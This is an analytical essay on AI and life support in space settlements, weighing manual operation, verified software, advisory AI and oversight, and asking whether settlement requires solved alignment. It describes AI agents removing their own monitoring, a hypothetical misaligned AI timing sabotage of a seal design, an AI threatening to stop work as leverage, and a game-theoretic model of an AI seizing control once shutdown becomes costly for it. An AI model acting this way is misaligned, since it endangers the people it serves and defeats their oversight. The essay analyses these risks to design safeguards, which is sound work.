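Supplying oxygen from a tank takes little more than a valve and a gauge, while making it from recycled water takes a chain of machines. Jones, in *Design and Analysis of a Flexible, Reliable Deep Space Life Support System*, estimates that the space station's five main recycling machines would together fail about once every 63 days. Even if spare parts fixed nine failures in ten, a crew would have about an 80 percent chance, over 1,000 days, of a failure that spares could not fix. If the crew instead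 relied on tanks of oxygen and water, with canisters of lithium hydroxide to absorb carbon dioxide, and carried 10 percent extra, the supplies would fail them on about one in 17,000 missions of that length. The failure rates come from component data published in 1968, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the gap between the two systems is very large.

The disadvantage of storage is its mass. Stored supplies and their containers come to 9.3 kilograms per person per day. Recycling equipment comes to 730 kilograms per person, including an allowance for power and cooling, plus 0.2 kilograms of supplies a day. Recycling therefore becomes lighter after

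730 / (9.3 − 0.2) ≈ 80 days

However, one set of machines would be too unreliable for a long mission, and every backup set adds mass. For missions of up to about 800 days, the lightest design that met Jones's safety target stored all the oxygen and lithium hydroxide but only a quarter of the water, and recycled the rest of the water. It weighed about half as much as storing everything. If all the recycling machines broke, the stored water would be just enough to keep a resting person alive in a cool room. Jones (2023) also favours this kind of mixture in *Mars Transit Life Support, Open, Closed, or Mixed?*

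On longer missions, six sets of recycling machines weigh less than the stores, so a permanent settlement would have to recycle. Jones (2019) calculates in *Moon Base Life Support Design Depends on Launch Cost* that for 100 people on the Moon, recycling becomes cheaper than resupply after 54 to 215 days, depending on launch prices. In *Program Promotion Can Distort Space Systems Engineering and Deny Risk* (2019), he criticises life-support planners for pursuing ever more complete recycling after cheaper launches had made supplies from Earth more attractive. His criticism makes sense for expeditions, but a settlement that had lost contact with Earth could not order supplies.

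Stores would still be valuable as a reserve. The table shows what 100 people would need for 26 months (780 days). It uses the rates that *Logistics Rates and Assumptions For Future Human Spaceflight Missions Beyond LEO* (Lynch, Goodliff and colleagues, 2023) gives for an average-sized astronaut living on a planetary surface.

| Supply | Kilograms per person per day | Tonnes for 100 people |
|---|---|---|
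| Oxygen | 0.84 | 65.5 |
| High-pressure oxygen bottles | 1.27 | 98.9 |
| Water for drinking, food, washing and toilets | 3.20 | 249.6 |
| Water containers | 0.18 | 14.0 |
| Lithium hydroxide canisters | 1.75 | 136.5 |
| Packaged food | 2.36 | 184.1 |
| Total | 9.60 | 748.6 |

The total is about 37 times the mass of the Mars Seed cargo. Large fixed tanks would save nearly 80 tonnes, because the portable oxygen bottles in NASA's figures weigh more than the oxygen in them.

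A settlement with this stock could survive a missed delivery, but it would not be self-sufficient, because the stock would run out on day 781. Mars Seed's equipment would make a surplus of 24 kilograms of oxygen a day, so filling the oxygen bottles would take seven and a half years even if nobody breathed any of the surplus. Each lithium hydroxide canister works only once, and the settlers would need a source of lithium to make more.

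A much smaller reserve would do more to reduce dependence on AI. A thirty-day reserve of everything except food would weigh about 22 tonnes. If carbon dioxide removal failed, settlers would have a month to find the fault, instead of half a day before their thinking suffered. They would no longer need an AI that could respond faster than people, but they would still need someone or something able to find the fault.

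### Running the plant by hand

Some safety devices need neither software nor electricity. A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, and engineers can hang a hatch so that escaping air pushes it shut. But each device responds to only one condition, and somebody has to inspect it, because a seized valve looks much like a working one.

Designers can also make faults less urgent. *Ultra Reliable Closed Loop Life Support for Long Space Missions*, by Jones and Ewert, gives the example of a wastewater processor with four pumps. When one fails, the processor loses a quarter of its flow, and the other three can make up the loss by running a third faster. The repair can then wait until morning, although the design requires more pumps and uses more power.

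With thermostats and PID controllers on each machine, people could do the supervisory control themselves. They would have to do it day and night. One post takes 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours a year, and a person who works 40 hours a week for 45 weeks, with the rest of the year for leave, illness and training, works 1,800:

8,760 / 1,800 ≈ 4.9

Each post therefore takes about five people, or four if they work 48-hour weeks. At five per post, a settlement would need about 110 people to staff all 22 of mission control's consoles permanently.

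A plant limited to essential systems would need fewer posts. Suppose it had six: air, water, power, cooling, pressure and fire combined, and shift supervisor. At five people per post, it would need 30 people, which is 30 percent of a settlement of 100 but only 6 percent of a town of 500.

Repairs would take more people. One hundred people would need 88 machines of the kinds used on the space station, based on the capacities in Jones's Moon base study. One of these machines would break down about every four days at the failure rates in his comparison with storage. Larger machines would mean fewer breakdowns, but each one would be more serious.

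Manual operation removes the need for AI in routine control, but it takes up a large share of a small settlement's labour and does not provide knowledge the operators lack.

### Software that people can check completely

Narrow software could save much of this labour without anyone having to trust an AI's judgement. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a NASA survey, describes a seven-month experiment in which astronauts on the space station used such software 22 times to manage a water-quality analyser and some support computers. For the analyser, the software monitored 22 pieces of data, detected 70 possible faults and made plans of up to six activities chosen from 12, subject to ten constraints.

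A task this small can be checked exhaustively. If no activity is repeated, there are

12 + 12×11 + … + 12×11×10×9×8×7 = 773,664

possible plans, and an ordinary computer could test every one against all ten constraints before launch.

Larger programs have too many possible states for this, but engineers can sometimes use *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification in every case. For an airlock, the specification might be that both doors are never unlocked at once. Trying to prove that the program never read past the end of its data would have exposed the flaw behind the CrowdStrike outage. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, as long as people trusted the much smaller program that checked the proof.

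A proof requires an exact specification, which somebody has to write and then revise whenever the equipment changes. It also covers only what the specification covers. The software in Cooling Loop A did what its designers wanted when it stopped the pump, but half the station's equipment was then in danger of overheating. Proofs suit doors, valves and shutdown rules, but not the diagnosis of unforeseen faults, because nobody can write a complete specification for that.

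### Advice without control

An AI could help with unfamiliar faults without being able to operate any equipment. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) describes a prototype based on a false alarm on the space station on 14 January 2015. The station's computers warned that toxic ammonia might be leaking into the cabin from a heat exchanger. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew sheltered in the Russian part of the station. Controllers on the ground found none of the other signs expected from a leak and traced the warning to a faulty data unit. Restarting the unit cleared the alarm.

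The prototype replays this event on a ship bound for Mars that gets no help from the ground. It lets the AI agent take actions that gather information, but not actions that change the ship.

| Who or what | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Talk to the crew, choose questions and inspections from a fixed list, explain the evidence | Set the ranking of possible causes, operate equipment, declare the problem solved by itself |
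| Fixed software | Isolate the ventilation, rank the causes, check permissions, carry out approved procedures | Make other important changes without the crew's approval |
| Crew | Report what they saw, and approve, change, refuse or postpone a proposed action | Enter the suspect area to inspect it |

In the demonstration, artificial sensor data triggered the alarm. The agent spoke to the crew through a small robot, confirmed that they had isolated themselves and asked whether they had noticed any irritation, haze or droplets. The diagnostic software continued to treat a real leak as possible whatever they answered, because people can miss a leak. The agent then sent a mobile robot to a mock-up of the heat exchanger, where it took a photograph and returned a simulated reading that showed no ammonia.

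The software now ranked a faulty instrument as the most likely cause. After the crew approved, a fixed program reset the mock instrument, and a separate simulated reading also showed no ammonia. The system recorded each step so engineers on Earth could review it later. It also distinguished between a robot that had found no ammonia and one that had failed to take a reading, which could save lives if a robot got stuck on the way.

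Lopez-Francos and colleagues report that the sequence ran from beginning to end, which shows that the parts work together. They did not measure whether the system diagnosed faults better or faster than a crew without it, and leave that for future work. All the AI models ran on a local computer.

The design would prevent incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents removed their own monitoring, provided that the agent could not alter the software that checks permissions. Settlers could put that software on a separate computer that accepts requests from the agent but no new code. The agent would still influence the crew's decisions, because it chooses which evidence to collect and explains what it means. If the agent never sent the robot to the right pipe, the crew might approve a harmful action for reasons that looked sound.

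Daphne-AT, an earlier assistant, monitors life-support readings, suggests causes of problems and shows the crew the relevant procedures. Texas A&M Engineering reports that graduate students in a virtual-reality habitat solved more problems in less time with it, and with less mental effort. But it made no significant difference to how quickly professionals solved problems in HERA, a NASA practice habitat on the ground, where eight crews of four each spent 45 days. Daniel Selva, who led the research, thinks the professionals' training and experience partly explain this. If so, settlers would gain most from such an assistant in the fields they knew least about.

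### A second model as a checker

Settlers could also use one AI model to check the advice of a different one. The ammonia prototype used separate models for conversation, speech recognition and interpreting images, but they did not check each other's output.

The benefit depends on how often the checker catches the adviser's mistakes. Suppose the adviser is wrong 2 percent of the time. A checker that missed a tenth of those mistakes would let through bad advice 0.2 percent of the time. If the two models shared so many weaknesses that the checker missed half, the figure would be 1 percent.

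A checker also raises false alarms. If the adviser made 200 sound recommendations a day and the checker wrongly rejected 5 percent of them, people would have to settle ten needless disputes daily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid, so settlers might start ignoring the checker.

The same paper tests whether language models rely too much on assurances from other software, and whether it helps to make a model commit to its own answer first. A settlement could apply this by getting the checker's own diagnosis before showing it the adviser's. For some claims, a second model is a poor checker. A hand-held gas meter is a better check on the adviser's conclusion that the air is safe, because the meter cannot share a mistake the adviser learned in training.

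### Approving advice that nobody can judge

Crew approval prevents harm only if the crew notices bad advice, and people have a poor record of catching automation's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

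*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right, but produced no significant gain on those it had got wrong. When people saw the AI's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

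An emergency could make this worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are mentally overloaded. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on time pressure alone as mixed. It also cites a finding by Dreiseitl and Binder that less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when software disagreed with them. In a settlement of a few hundred people, the only person available to judge a diagnosis might be a beginner in that field, who may benefit most from an AI assistant but also be most easily misled by it.

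People can also reject good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases, compared with 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. This was one trial of an old model, but it shows that a person with the final say can fail to benefit from a better diagnostician. Training in how AI works may not stop people from accepting bad advice, since physicians with such training still followed wrong advice in another trial.

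Better procedures would help crews rely less on AI. *Trusting the Tool* reports evidence that people do so when they have to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation. Explanations also help when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. In the ammonia case, the crew could write down their own ranking of the causes before hearing the agent's. They could also ask for a quick test that could prove the agent wrong, such as a reading from a second sensor. Testing the AI's explanation would be much harder for a slow decline in a farm, where it might take a whole growing season.

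*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing whether people can recognise mistakes in an AI's advice. A settlement could plant errors in practice recommendations not connected to real equipment. If an operator caught all of 30 planted errors, the settlers could be 95 percent confident that the operator would miss fewer than about one in ten similar errors. The drills would take time, might make people distrust good advice, and would test only the kinds of mistake that somebody had thought to plant.

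### Skills that people stop using

Manual operation is a useful backup only while people remember how to do it. The best evidence on whether AI erodes skill comes from medicine, and the results conflict. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopies, which doctors use to look for growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found a type of growth that can become cancerous 28.4 percent of the time before AI became routine and 22.4 percent of the time afterward. Something else may have changed over the same period, so this study alone cannot show that AI caused the decline.

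A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The less experienced doctors found growths of at least five millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after it was taken away. The last figure was not significantly different from the first once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

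This is only mildly reassuring for a settlement. The doctors still did every examination themselves, while the AI pointed out things on a screen they were already watching. People whose AI ran an air plant might go months without making a decision, and the dependence could last for decades. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a closer parallel, a radiation-treatment department where AI had taken over much of the planning. One staff member feared that if the system stopped for a week, the department would be in serious trouble before its people had relearned how to work without it. That is an impression from an interview, but a settlement could measure its own dependence by switching its AI off for a week while its stores were full.

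Practice also takes staff time. If each of 30 plant operators spent one shift in ten working without the AI, the settlement would use the equivalent of three full-time workers to preserve their skills. That is a small burden compared with losing the air plant. Skill at diagnosing rare faults would be harder to preserve, because the operators would need realistic faults to practise on, and perhaps only the AI could invent them.

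### How large a plant people can run

Manual operation also becomes harder as a settlement grows. With station-sized machines, a town of 500 people would need more than 400 of them, and at Jones's rates more than one would break down every day. There would be about 25 times as many pairs of machines in which one could affect the other as in a settlement of 100. Six people on duty might not be able to keep track of all this, even with good displays.

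Larger machines would help, as would storage tanks between them to keep a fault in one from quickly reaching the next. Settlers could also divide the town into separate habitats, each with a plant small enough for people to understand. Five habitats of 100 people would need 150 operators, or 30 percent of the population, compared with 30 operators for a single plant. Ten habitats of 50 would need 300 operators, leaving 200 people, including children, for farming, medicine, repairs, teaching and all other work.

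If narrow software took over three of the six posts, five habitats would need only 75 operators. But if the software failed, those 75 would have to run twice as many posts until it was working again, and some might not have run the automated posts by hand for years.

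## Does settlement presuppose solved alignment?

Settlers can check narrow software thoroughly before they rely on it. They cannot do the same with an AI that diagnoses unfamiliar faults or designs new equipment. If they need such an AI to survive, and nobody can be sure of its goals, a settlement looks like a poor refuge from misaligned AI. That suspicion amounts to an argument with three premises:

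1. A self-sufficient settlement needs advanced AI in vital roles.
2. That AI could destroy the settlement if it were misaligned.
3. Only solved alignment can give settlers enough confidence that it is not misaligned.

If all three are true, a settlement cannot insure humanity against misaligned AI until somebody has solved alignment.

This conclusion implies that a settlement would be worthless as insurance against AI, whether or not researchers solve alignment before the settlers leave. If researchers solve it, people on Earth can make their own AI safe and do not need the insurance. If researchers do not solve it, the settlers take an AI that may be misaligned, and the insurance fails just when they need it.

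### Is factory automation enough?

In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), Metzger argues that industry in space does not need advanced AI. He proposes landing mining and manufacturing robots on the Moon and having them make more and more of their own parts, until the industry can copy itself without imports. He writes that this requires only the kind of automation that companies were already putting into factories, and that the industry is therefore "not a threat by itself".

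Metzger's best example is a factory run by the Japanese company Fanuc, where robots built about 50 other robots a day and could work unsupervised for up to 30 days. Metzger also uses a scale devised by the roboticist Hans Moravec. "Lizard-like" robots can sense and handle things, which is all that a factory needs if everything is in its place. "Mouse-like" robots learn from experience, "monkey-like" ones use a mental model of the world to judge an action before trying it, and "human-like" ones have general intelligence.

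Repairs require more than factory automation. Metzger says that the robots of 2016 could not troubleshoot and repair other robots, so a breakdown might stop work until a replacement arrived from Earth, and the replacement might fail in the same way because nobody had found the cause. He therefore wanted astronauts at the site. AI has since become much better at diagnosis, but this does not show that factory automation is enough. A machine that can work out why an unfamiliar pump keeps failing, and then redesign it, is far above the lizard level and capable enough that its goals matter.

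NASA's planners already expected to need such abilities in 1980. *Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, from a summer study that year, lists "learning and hypothesis formation" among the six classes of technology that future missions would need most urgently. This is roughly what engineers do when no procedure fits a fault. Another chapter from the study, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), proposes a lunar factory that could build copies of itself, and includes maintenance and repair in the work to automate. But people would control the factory remotely and could reprogram it, so they would still supply some of the intelligence.

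People living in a settlement could do the troubleshooting that Metzger gave to astronauts, and a town with several experts in every field might manage the redesign too. Speed alone is a weak reason to give diagnosis to an AI. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) gives the example of an 18-hour repair: eight hours to find the fault, four in a queue, four to replace the part and two to test it. Cutting diagnosis to one hour shortens the repair to 11 hours, but if the part takes 30 days to arrive, the total only falls from 738 hours to 731.

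A settlement could therefore do without advanced AI, but it would have to be large, and large settlements take a long time to build. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate that a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century. Keeping three specialists in each of 200 fields would require far fewer people, but a settlement would probably be too small even for that for decades. It would also have to automate or staff its farms, and Metzger lists food among the industries where automation still needed much development. Founders with a capable AI would probably use it during those decades, and their successors might never learn to live without it.

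### What an AI with limited authority could still do

If people and simple safety software control the valves, as in the prototype for handling ammonia alarms, a misaligned AI cannot kill everyone with one command. It would have to get people to do the damage, which takes longer and gives them chances to notice.

A misaligned AI would still have opportunities, mostly in the work that settlers needed it for. For example, it might design a new seal for the air plants in five separate habitats, which the settlers fit in one habitat first and then in one more each year. A flaw that appears within a year will harm only one habitat, but one that takes five years to appear will affect all five. An honest mistake could appear at any time, whereas a misaligned AI that knew the schedule could choose a material that would last until every habitat had the new seal. Settlers could protect themselves by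 keeping the old design in some habitats, if they could still make the old seals.

If the settlers had forgotten how to do the AI's job, the AI could stop working, or threaten to, and might not need sabotage.

In *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence* (Frontiers in Space Technologies, 2023), Richards, Cernev and colleagues propose hard limits on AI that controls vital life-sustaining equipment. They describe four levels of oversight, in which people intervene a lot, a moderate amount, a little or not at all, and would require life support to stay always at one of the first two. They also want fail-safes that make an AI fall back on cautious fixed rules or ask people for guidance, and a switch that shuts it down completely after a serious security breach. Settlers could use that switch safely only if they could run the air system without the AI. Richards and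 colleagues warn that human oversight is not a "silver bullet", because people's ability to intervene has limits as systems become more complex.

Working away from Earth also makes strict oversight harder. Potapov (2026) observes in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* that building industry there tends to require more autonomous machines and looser real-time supervision, which can shift control away from people. This applies most clearly to robots that build a base before anyone arrives. Settlers living beside the machines would have no signal delay, but a few dozen people supervising hundreds of machines might still approve many decisions without checking them closely. Limiting an AI's authority would make it slower and harder for the AI to destroy a settlement, but could not rule this out if the AI did most of the engineering.

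### Trusting one system

Solved alignment would let people trust any AI built with the right methods. Settlers only have to trust the one or few systems they take with them to do a known set of jobs. Similarly, an airline can be confident in the aircraft it flies without knowing how to make every possible aircraft safe.

Settlers could build this confidence without a general theory of alignment. They could choose one model, keep it unchanged and record how it behaves. Richards and colleagues recommend loosening oversight in steps as a system proves consistent, predictable and reliable. They would tighten it again when the system faced new kinds of decision or had to weigh mission success against human safety. Turyshev would measure how often an AI misses faults, how often it intervenes wrongly and how long recovery takes. He would also put independent limits on its commands.

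A good record can mislead, however, if the AI has reasons to behave well that later disappear. Potapov's main argument shows how this might happen, although he presents it as grounds for optimism. He builds on a model by Saklakov in which an AI can either cooperate with people, who may shut it down, or pay a cost to seize control and remove that risk. Suppose the AI gains one unit of value for each year it operates, values each year at a fraction γ of the year before, and has a chance p of being shut down each year. In a simplified version of the model, cooperating is worth

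1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

and seizing control is worth

1 / (1 − γ) − C

where C is the cost of the conflict. With γ = 0.99 and p = 1 percent, cooperating is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 100 − C. The AI therefore does better by cooperating if a conflict would cost it more than about 50.

Potapov argues that the opportunity to build an independent industrial base off Earth would make an AI more likely to cooperate. While the base still needed parts from Earth, a conflict would cut off its supplies, so the cost of conflict, C, would be high. As the base became independent, people would lose the power to shut the AI down. If p fell to 0.1 percent, cooperating would be worth about 91, and the AI would gain from a conflict only if C were less than 9. Potapov does not think this removes the need for alignment, since an AI with no reason to fight people may still have no wish to help them.

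The argument is less reassuring for a base with people in it. Settlers could still switch the AI off after the settlement became self-sufficient, so p might stay at 1 percent. But C could fall, because the AI would no longer have supplies from Earth to lose. If C dropped from 60 to 20, a misaligned AI that had cooperated for decades would do better by taking over. Its excellent record would come entirely from years when cooperating served it better. The numbers are invented, and real AI systems may not reason like this. But the loss of dependence on Earth is unavoidable, because a settlement has to be self-sufficient to serve as a backup.

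Settlers would also eventually have to replace any AI system they trusted. Computers wear out, and Turyshev says that each new generation of hardware needs fresh evidence that it works. A new AI model would too. Over centuries, settlers would have to approve many successors, some perhaps designed by the AI they were replacing. Testing one system might be enough for the first few decades, but a settlement meant to last indefinitely would need something closer to a general method for verifying new ones.

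### Four cases instead of two

The settlement's AI could be aligned while the most powerful AI on Earth is not, or the reverse. The dilemma leaves out both cases because it assumes that either everyone has aligned AI or nobody does.

| | Earth's most powerful AI is aligned | Earth's most powerful AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Settlement's AI is aligned** | Neither world needs insurance against AI | The insurance pays if Earth's AI does not reach the settlement |
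| **Settlement's AI is misaligned** | The settlement may be lost, and Earth may be in danger | Both worlds may be lost |

A settlement could provide insurance against an AI disaster on Earth if settlers used an older, weaker system that they had tested for years while companies on Earth raced ahead with stronger ones. It could also do so after researchers had solved alignment, if a reckless developer on Earth ignored their methods. The dilemma's premise that solving alignment makes this insurance unnecessary is therefore false.

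The insurance might still be worth very little. Turyshev calculates the benefit of a working settlement as the chance of losing everyone on Earth multiplied by the chance that the settlement survives if that happens. Suppose, for illustration, that misaligned AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth this century. If it does, the settlement's AI has a 20 percent chance of being aligned, and in that case there is a 30 percent chance that Earth's AI never reaches the settlement. The benefit is

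10% × 20% × 30% = 0.6%

so the settlement lowers the risk of extinction from 10 to 9.4 percent. The 20 percent is low because it applies only to futures in which developers on Earth have failed. Settlers who got their AI from the same developers would probably have the same problem, even if they would have been safe in most other futures.

The calculation also assumes that the settlement is ready in time. Turyshev points out that a settlement finished after a catastrophe does nothing to prevent the loss. If the 10 percent risk were spread evenly over the century, the benefit would fall to about 0.4 percentage points if the settlement took 30 years to become self-sufficient, and to about 0.1 if it took 80. The danger may come early. Gottlieb expects that superintelligence, if anyone develops it, will arrive before or alongside space colonization.

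A settlement could even add to the danger. Fenwick (2022) reports in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* that Deudney worries people on Earth could not stop distant colonies from developing unfriendly AI. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes how a hostile AI in space might build an enormous laser or steer a large meteorite at Earth. An aligned AI with only Earth's resources might be unable to stop it.

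Suppose that in the 90 percent of futures where Earth's own AI does no such harm, the settlement's AI has a 2 percent chance of being misaligned and, if it is, a 30 percent chance of destroying Earth and the settlement. The added risk is

90% × 2% × 30% = 0.54%

which cancels nearly all of the 0.6 percent benefit. Gottlieb doubts that settlers would be more reckless with superintelligence than people on Earth, because they would know that distance did not protect them from it. That gives them a reason to be careful, but careful people can still build a misaligned AI by accident.

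### Three claims of different strength

Somebody who says that settlement presupposes solved alignment could mean any of three things.

| Claim | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| Settlers need dependable AI | True wherever AI does vital work |
| Insurance against AI needs an aligned AI on site | True unless the settlement can survive without advanced AI |
| No settlement is possible before someone solves alignment | Unsupported |

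Dependability covers more than alignment, since an aligned AI can still misread a sensor or run on a faulty chip.

Using a settlement as insurance against AI is more demanding, but it does not strictly require solved alignment. An AI can be aligned without anyone being able to prove it. Settlers who took an unproven system would be risking their lives, and the settlement would work as insurance only if the system happened to be aligned. Solving alignment first would greatly improve their odds. A settlement without advanced AI would avoid this risk, but it might be easier to attack because it could not use the AI defence against harmful messages that *Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests.

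Unsolved alignment would make a settlement more dangerous, but it would not make one impossible. People on Earth already rely on AI that nobody can guarantee is aligned, and they could do the same on Mars at greater risk. Other problems may also take longer to solve than alignment. Turyshev says that existing evidence does not establish how people would respond to a lifetime of partial gravity and space radiation, or whether they could have healthy children there who could later have children of their own. He concludes that nobody can yet put a date on an independent population beyond Earth. Researchers might solve alignment, or fail disastrously, long before such a population exists.

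### Asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war

A settlement that offered no protection against AI might still be worth building for other reasons. Gottlieb accepts that misaligned AI is a plausible exception to the backup argument, but he says this shows only that settlement cannot deal with every risk, which nobody thought it could.

Protection against other disasters is a good reply to anyone who dismisses settlement because of AI. An asteroid that hit Earth would not make a settlement's AI misaligned or physically reach the settlement. If the settlement's AI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned in such a future, and the settlement does not fail in other ways, it lowers the extinction risk from a disaster with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth by 0.8 percentage points. That is more than the 0.6-point reduction for AI, a danger ten times as likely. A settlement probably protects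 against pandemics and nuclear war better than against AI but less well than against asteroids, since a ship could carry an infection and a war could spread to the settlement or cut off supplies it still needed.

The settlement also has to compete with cheaper protection on Earth. NASA's DART spacecraft has already changed an asteroid's orbit, and protected stores of food and energy could help people survive a war or a huge volcanic eruption. Turyshev compares a settlement with an alternative that would prevent half of the losses. He assumes that the settlement's extra cost is a thousandth of the value placed on avoiding the loss. If the settlement has a 90 percent chance of surviving the disaster, it is worth the extra cost only when the chance of the disaster is above

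0.001 / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25%

If an unreliable AI lowered the settlement's chance of survival to 60 percent, the threshold would rise to 1 percent. At 50 percent or below, the settlement would not be worth its extra cost as insurance, however likely the disaster was. Even the lower threshold is above the Oxford post's estimate for natural dangers, which is less than one in a million per year, or less than 0.01 percent per century. On these assumptions, the case for a settlement would have to rest mainly on dangers that people create, such as engineered pandemics.

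### Rules for AI in space

Chris argues in *Security Among The Stars* that settlement can make humanity much safer at a manageable cost "if done right". Richards and colleagues try to explain what doing it right would mean for AI. They consider AI essential to settling space and ask governments to regulate it without delaying settlement until alignment is completely solved.

One of their concerns is that commercial pressure will make it harder to give AI the right goals. A maintenance program designed to cut costs and increase launches might ignore worn equipment. They compare this with the faulty O-ring seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A company-run settlement could have the same problem if its AI earned a better score for postponing repairs.

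Richards and colleagues want neutral outsiders to check the data that AI systems use, and experts to examine the algorithms. Systems would keep accessible logs of their decisions so that investigators could learn from near misses, such as a failure in water recycling. Independent auditors would regularly review a central registry of approved systems. Richards and colleagues would build these rules into an international standard by expanding NASA's framework for the ethical use of AI, which currently covers only civilian missions.

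These measures would work best against bad data, badly chosen goals and careless operators. They would work less well against an AI that understood the audits and hid its aims. Enforcement would also be difficult, because inspectors from Earth would take months to reach Mars and could not come at all if a catastrophe destroyed Earth. The settlers would then need their own copy of the registry and people who knew how to run the tests.
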